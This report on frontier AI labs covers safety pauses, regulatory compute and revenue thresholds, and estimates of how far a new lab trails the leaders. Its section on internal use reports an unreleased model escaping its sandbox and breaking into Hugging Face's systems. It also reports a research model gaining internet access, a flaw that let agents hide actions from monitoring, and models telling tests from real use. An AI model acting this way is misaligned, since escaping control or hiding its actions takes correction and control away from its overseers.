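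These percentages depend on strong assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single race whose winner's AI decides the outcome for everyone. It also assumes that capabilities are fixed, all teams feel the same enmity, and no government or agreement restrains them. It leaves out learning about safety from use, which is the main benefit claimed for gradual release, and it assumes that precautions only slow a team down. In a LessWrong discussion titled *AI arms race*, a reader objected that a team might need some safety for its system to work at all. Customers avoid unreliable products, so precautions against everyday failures can help a lab compete, but it is less clear that customers reward precautions against a rare disaster.

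### Using a model before its release

A lab that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. At 14.5 ECI points of progress a year, employees with a six-month head start would be using a model about 7 points better than the best public one.

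In 2026, the leading labs restricted several models that they could have sold widely. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited group of customers and kept the model's strongest cyber abilities for approved testers. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

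Restricting customer access did not prevent incidents inside the labs. In July, an unreleased OpenAI system escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that researchers took about a week to discover this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had monitoring tools that could detect what a model intended to do, but hadn't applied them to this test because it underestimated the system.

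That incident contributed to the first of three pauses in the second half of the year.

| Announced | Lab | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of Astra; its largest planned run also stayed on hold | More than two weeks | The July incident and other signs of unwanted behaviour |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
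| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Higher safety standards, no incident |

During the August pause, OpenAI moved resources into safety work, as Heath (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used those days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it repaired the flaws they found.

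The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither evaluator had verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

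Anthropic's pause left smaller research projects running, so the company will lose less than six weeks of progress. Amodei said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### Which dangers gradual release can catch

Gradual release is good at revealing problems that come from large numbers of users, such as scams, biased answers, unexpected uses and effects on particular jobs. A lab can correct many of these before the next version. Some faults may appear only once people use the model. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

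No release schedule would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face or kept the research model off the internet in September, because neither system had been released. Thieves can also steal an unreleased model's weights, and a lab can use the model to speed up its research. Holding a model back longer gives these problems more time to occur.

OpenAI had been releasing models for years, but that experience did not keep it from underestimating this one. A lab therefore also needs to take small steps inside the company, with a safety check before each increase in what a model is allowed to do.

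OpenAI has adopted some of these checks. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. It also describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development, not just at release, for any model with "Critical" cyber abilities.

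Amodei wants similar checks in law. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* reports that his proposal would bar a company from using a new model for research that increases capabilities in the first 14 days after training it. If the model were much stronger than its predecessors, the company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. The proposal would allow limited exceptions for safety work. At the recent pace of progress, models gain about 2.4 to 3.6 ECI points in 60 to 90 days, close to the gain from a quarterly release.

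OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A lab could move up to the next level only after proving that its safeguards were good enough. The leaders suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss described earlier. Pachocki admits that labs calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Like loss, perplexity is also a poor guide to usefulness.

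### What a new lab has to do

Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks describe how a company will manage risks as its models improve, and most of what they contain is voluntary. A new lab should write its framework before its first large training run. After the incidents of 2026, a framework that covers only public release would miss some of the most serious risks.

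The lab also needs outside testers who can criticise it freely. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that testers may fear losing early access if they report unflattering results. The paper proposes that a neutral board choose who gets access during a staged release. A lab that releases nothing could use such a board to show that its internal models are under control without revealing how they work.

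Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which labs to regulate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explains that a lab knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but often learns what a model can do only afterwards. Some laws add a revenue threshold to spare small companies, but this also spares a lab that has billions from investors and no sales.

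California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million.

| | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model at release | Yes | Yes |
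| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A lab without revenue is exempt from important duties in California, including the duty to report on internal use of its models, which matters most for a lab that doesn't release them. A lab that belongs to a large company, as xAI does, can't get this exemption because its affiliates' revenue also counts.

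The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A lab in Illinois should check the compute and revenue thresholds in SB 315 before assuming that it is too small to be covered.

The EU's AI Act has no revenue exemption for models above its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Their developers have to notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with no sales can still be fined. But a lab that never offers its model in the EU probably avoids most of these duties.

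By the estimates in earlier sections, Arcee's Trinity Large is below both compute thresholds. Thinking Machines' Inkling, at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, is just above the European threshold and far below the Californian one. Fixed thresholds also become less effective as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take less than 2 × 10²⁵ in a year. A research-first lab with an unusually efficient method could build a dangerous model and stay below the thresholds.

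### Who pays for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Signatories from outside the leading labs included John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab.

In August there was no formal agreement to slow down, though the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when needed.

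Smaller companies objected that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026). Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most compute, money and customers.

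A freeze would also cost a lab without revenue more, relative to its means. Under the earlier budget for a small new lab, a six-week pause would spend about $85–200 million of investors' money if the bills continued, while Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling their existing models.

Some critics think the leading labs would profit from a slowdown. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, argues that most business customers don't use the newest models, so labs can earn more by selling what they already have. She adds that a slowdown invites rules that would hurt cheaper open-weight rivals. Her first point fits Anthropic's accounts poorly, since most of the company's revenue comes from recent models. But a freeze on all labs would keep those models current for longer, and Anthropic could spend less on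 training replacements.

A slowdown that stops every lab protects the leaders, because Bellamy's institute stays six months behind. If it stops only the strongest models, the institute can keep training and narrow the gap, as long as it doesn't depend on copying new releases. California's revenue threshold already favours newcomers in this way, but it also exempts some labs that could become dangerous.

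Amodei says his proposed rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide which companies those are. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, meaning it was shaping rules to keep out competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, replies that companies lose influence over an issue as it becomes more politically important. Voters are paying attention to AI, but they are unlikely to follow a technical argument about thresholds, and the thresholds are where a leading company could do a competitor the most damage.

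Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that claim is wrong, a delay of a few weeks and better security won't be enough.

Labs can't easily agree on a pace among themselves. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they made an illegal deal to slow AI development. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. The delay Anthropic announced a month later is a small exception. President Trump opposes a slowdown and says only China would be happy about one. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that a slowdown would help China less than he implies, because Chinese labs would have fewer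 new American models to learn from.

A legal limit would avoid the antitrust problem, but a new lab can't yet tell whether the limit would cover it. At six months behind, Bellamy's institute could count as "near" the frontier and be covered, or it could be free to catch up.

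## Judging whether a new lab can reach the frontier

A regulator assessing whether a lab is near the frontier faces much the same problem as an investor deciding whether to fund it. Both can estimate how large a model the lab can train with its funding, then compare that with the models the leading labs will be training by the time it finishes.

### From money to a training run

1. Add up the money the lab can spend before it finishes the model. Count promised investment only if it is likely to arrive.
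2. Multiply by the share that goes to compute.
3. Multiply by the share of compute spending left for the final training run.
4. Convert the result to FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, a dollar buys about 6.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
5. Divide by the likely size of the largest run at the finishing date.
6. Adjust for better methods, distillation, staff and revenue.

A hypothetical lab with $1.2 billion that spends 70% of it on compute has a compute budget of $840 million. Spending 15% of that budget ($126 million) on the final training run would buy about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while spending 50% ($420 million) would buy about 2.6 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so the lab's final run would be roughly a sixth as large in the first case and half as large in the second.

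Spending 70% on compute is at the top of the known range. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that compute made up 57–70% of total spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI counts stock compensation as spending, so a lab that pays its staff partly in stock can put a larger part of its cash into chips than these percentages.

Final runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of research compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, so 15% is ordinary. A lab could use 50% of its research compute on the final run only by skipping most experiments and copying a recipe that already works. If the recipe is out of date, even a very large run may disappoint. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller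 rivals. Some people suspect that xAI's methods lagged behind those of other labs.

Price and utilisation matter even more than the choice of share. At $3 per chip-hour and 15% utilisation, the lab gets only 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the smaller share and 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the larger one.

It also helps to check how long the training run would take. If the lab spends its $840 million evenly over a year, it can rent about 48,000 chips, and the larger final run would occupy all of them for six months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. That would be equivalent to about 1.6–2.4 million H100 chips, so the hypothetical lab would have 2–3% as many.

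### Comparing the run with a moving frontier

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. If the hypothetical lab finishes training in July 2027, two years after Grok 4, the largest run on this trend will use 25 times as much compute as Grok 4, or 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The table shows how much a new lab would gain from better methods. The last column uses the earlier lag formula, with the frontier's compute growing 5-fold each year and the compute needed for a fixed capability falling 6-fold each year.

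| Final run's share of compute | Lab's advantage in methods | Effective compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Compared with July 2027 trend | Months behind in July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | None | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | 16% | 0.6% | 18 |
| 15% | 3-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 47% | 1.9% | 14 |
| 15% | 10-fold | 7.9 × 10²⁶ | 157% | 6% | 10 |
| 50% | None | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 52% | 2% | 14 |
| 50% | 3-fold | 7.9 × 10²⁶ | 157% | 6% | 10 |
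| 50% | 10-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 523% | 21% | 6 |

With a 3-fold improvement and the larger share, the lab passes Grok 4, but that isn't enough to compete with the leaders two years after Grok 4. To match them, the lab would need methods about 48 times as efficient as theirs.

A new lab's methods give it an advantage only if the leaders don't have them. If everyone's methods become 3 times as efficient, the lab can beat an old model for less money but gets no closer to its rivals. The lag formula already includes this shared progress.

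The trend may be too steep. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong page, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos used about 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming three months on 300 megawatts of chips at 8-bit precision. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, expects the largest runs to grow from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, or about 3.9-fold a year. Both estimates are informal, and no developer has confirmed them. At that slower rate, the frontier in 2027 would be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the lab with the larger share and no special methods would be 11 months behind instead of 14.

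### Adjusting for chips, staff, revenue and distillation

By the same formula, multiplying the lab's effective compute by x shortens its lag by about 3.5 × ln(x) months.

- Newer chips might give the lab 1.9 times as much compute per dollar as in 2025, if they improve at the usual rate. That would save about two months.
- An inexperienced team that achieves 15% utilisation instead of 35% would add three months.
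- Twice as much money would save less than two and a half months.

Early revenue therefore does little to help the hypothetical lab build its next model. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round* gives a median forecast of $360 million in annualised revenue for Thinking Machines at the end of 2027. Even at Anthropic's gross margin of 85%, the same sales would add only about $300 million a year to the hypothetical lab's budget and cut its lag by less than a month. Revenue matters much more if it leads investors to fund the next step.

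Distillation can help more than any of these. By the estimate cited earlier, Chinese labs would be expected to be about 13 months behind based on compute alone, but they are only six or seven months behind by release date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber tests in October 2026. A lab that can legally train on a strong model's outputs might therefore cut its estimated lag by up to six months.

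MiniMax can serve as a rough test of the method. It spent about $32 million on the final runs of its 2025 models. Even if all of that had gone into one model, it would have bought about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4% of Grok 4's compute. The formula then gives a lag of 11 months. The best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind in 2026, so the method probably overestimates the lag for a lab that can train on the outputs of stronger models.

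Based on the larger final training run, the hypothetical lab would be an estimated 14 months behind the leaders. Newer chips and distillation could reduce the gap to about six months, and a weak team could widen it again to nine. The lab could plausibly stay within a year of the leaders, but with its funding it has almost no chance of overtaking them without a major discovery.

### What happened to earlier entrants

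Unlike this calculation, the share of similar labs that succeeded in the past (the base rate) reflects the effects of lawsuits, quarrels between founders and good luck.

The table covers labs that started between 2021 and 2024, publicly set out to train their own general-purpose models to compete with the best, and either raised at least $100 million or had a wealthy parent company.

| Outcome by December 2026 | Labs |
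|---|---|
| Led a general ranking | Anthropic, xAI |
| Stayed within about a year of the leaders | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax |
| Released models that were further behind | Mistral, Reflection AI |
| Lost their founders to a larger company | Inflection AI, Character.AI, Adept |
| Changed their aim | 01.AI, Baichuan |
| Have shown nothing | Safe Superintelligence |

The leaders of Adept, an American start-up, joined Amazon in 2024. The Chinese lab 01.AI gave up training the largest models in early 2025, and Baichuan, also Chinese, turned mainly to medicine. Some placements are debatable. MiniMax's rests largely on its 2025 models, and Mistral might move up a row if judged by a test that suits its models.

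Of these 13 labs, two (15%) led, and five (38%) led or stayed within a year of the lead. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 2–45% and 14–68%.

The conditions for counting a lab also affect the result. Z.ai makes one of the best open-weight models but doesn't count because it was founded in 2019. Arcee is excluded because it isn't trying to build the best model overall. Thinking Machines Lab, AMI Labs and the other labs founded since 2025 have had too little time to be fairly counted as failures.

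Survivorship bias is a bigger problem. People remember the labs that succeeded or failed spectacularly, but lists rarely include a lab that raised $100 million and quietly became a consultancy. The table certainly omits some labs, including StepFun in China and Reka in the United States, whose positions over time are harder to establish. If ten more labs met the conditions and none came within a year of the leaders, the rates would fall to 9% and 22%.

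The successful labs also had advantages that the invented lab lacks, such as a very wealthy backer or an early start. A forecaster should therefore start below 15% for the chance of leading, and the 48-fold shortfall in compute is a reason to lower that to perhaps 1–3%. The chance of staying within a year of the frontier could remain near 30%, since MiniMax did so with $141 million of research compute in one year.

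### Forecasts for individual labs

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six labs will first have a frontier model, with ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile. One of the six is Ineffable Intelligence, the lab of David Silver, who used to lead reinforcement learning research at DeepMind.

| Lab | Median date | Range | Median compute, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
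| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 gigawatts |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 gigawatts |
| Thinking Machines Lab | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 gigawatts |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 gigawatts |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 gigawatts |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.03 gigawatts |

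Ineffable Intelligence, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs have each raised $1.0–1.2 billion, about as much as the invented lab, and they have the latest forecast dates. However, Discovery Loop's forecast predates its $1.2 billion round.

FutureSearch (2026) counts a lab as having a frontier model if one of its models enters the top five of the Artificial Analysis index. For an unreleased model, it requires credible reporting and at least one independent expert assessment. The top-five rule is strict because one company can fill several places. Anthropic and OpenAI held all five when version 5 of the index came out, so even Google would not have qualified that day.

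FutureSearch concludes that people who fund these labs must be betting that today's language models will stop improving, since otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic will reach superintelligence first. This argument is reasonable for labs that need to win the race, but investors can also profit if a larger company buys the lab, or if the lab sells useful models without ever leading. FutureSearch itself thinks Thinking Machines could become a great business that way.

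None of the dates in the table has arrived, so the forecasts are untested, but the early evidence fits them. Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 in October 2026, when fifth place required 54.

### Why a compute threshold is not the frontier

Forecasts of how many large models will exist can make the frontier look much easier to reach. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2030 projection is 61 models in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

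In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share between large and small models as in past years. They expect 45–148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Epoch AI's median reaches 80 about a year earlier. The two projections use different methods but aren't independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's data.

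The projections are hard to check. Kumar and Manning counted two public models above 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025, but nobody seems to have published a comparable count for late 2026. Compute estimates for even a single model can differ widely. Epoch AI used GPT-4.5's test scores to estimate its compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold, while the outside estimate that Mertens and colleagues used was about 60 times higher, which would put the model far above it.

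The same uncertainty affects forecasting questions. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question on whether anyone will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. It will be resolved using developers' statements or, if there are none, Epoch AI's estimates. A lab could pass the threshold without outsiders being able to confirm it.

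By the start of 2027, when the count may reach 30, the largest run will be about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the 5-fold trend continues. A lab that has just passed 10²⁶ FLOP will have used less than 2% as much. An earlier compute threshold also went from rare to common within a few years. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* found only two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023.

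The 10²⁵ mark followed the same pattern. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it from 12 developers, including Saudi Aramco's Metabrain, which is not generally considered a frontier model.

Kumar and Manning expect a median of only 14–16 models a year with training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run. One company can release several of these models, so there may be fewer developers than models. Forecasts of the number of developers are rarer. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, only one or two companies keep paying for the largest runs. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest run will use a smaller share of all training compute than in the past, which would leave room for more companies at that scale.

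Whether a lab passes the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is of little use in judging how far it is behind the frontier. The hypothetical lab passes the threshold if it spends half of its compute budget on the final run and misses it if it spends 15%, but its lag differs by only about four months between the two cases.

### Signs that should change an estimate

An independently run evaluation is the best reason to revise an estimate, because it measures the model rather than the budget. Woodward and Rogoyski report, for example, that when the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 on writing software exploits, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. This was real progress, though the score is imprecise because the test had only 41 tasks. A developer's own score deserves less weight until someone else reproduces it.

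A high ranking can also overstate how useful a model is. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models tried real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. For AMI Labs, a text-based ranking would be a poor measure of progress. A better sign would be a world model beating language models on a recognised test, which FutureSearch gives a 15% chance of happening before 2028.

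Signed computing capacity is better evidence than announced capacity that a lab can reach the frontier, and the notice period matters as much as the amount of capacity. Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month for chips at Colossus 2, according to FutureSearch. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 100,000 chips, enough to train a model the size of Grok 4 in five and a half months. But either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, which is about half the time such a run would take.

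A loan without a supplier's guarantee is an especially good sign, because the lenders lose money if they have misjudged the lab. Epoch AI reports that lenders provided $4.5 billion without such a guarantee in Anthropic's June 2026 chip lease, at 8.5% interest. Most of the guaranteed debt paid 5.75%.

Repeat customers are better evidence of a new lab's prospects than a large first contract. A company may try a new model out of curiosity or to put pressure on its main supplier. If it renews after a leading lab has released a better model, the new lab probably offers something the leader doesn't. Growing sales to existing customers would also justify a higher estimate of how much money the lab can get for its next training run.

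Departures matter most when the people leaving run large training jobs or choose the experiments. If their loss reduces utilisation from 35% to 15%, the lab falls another three months behind. Inflection, Character.AI and Adept lost their founders, which ended their attempts to compete at the frontier. Thinking Machines lost three co-founders but still released its models.
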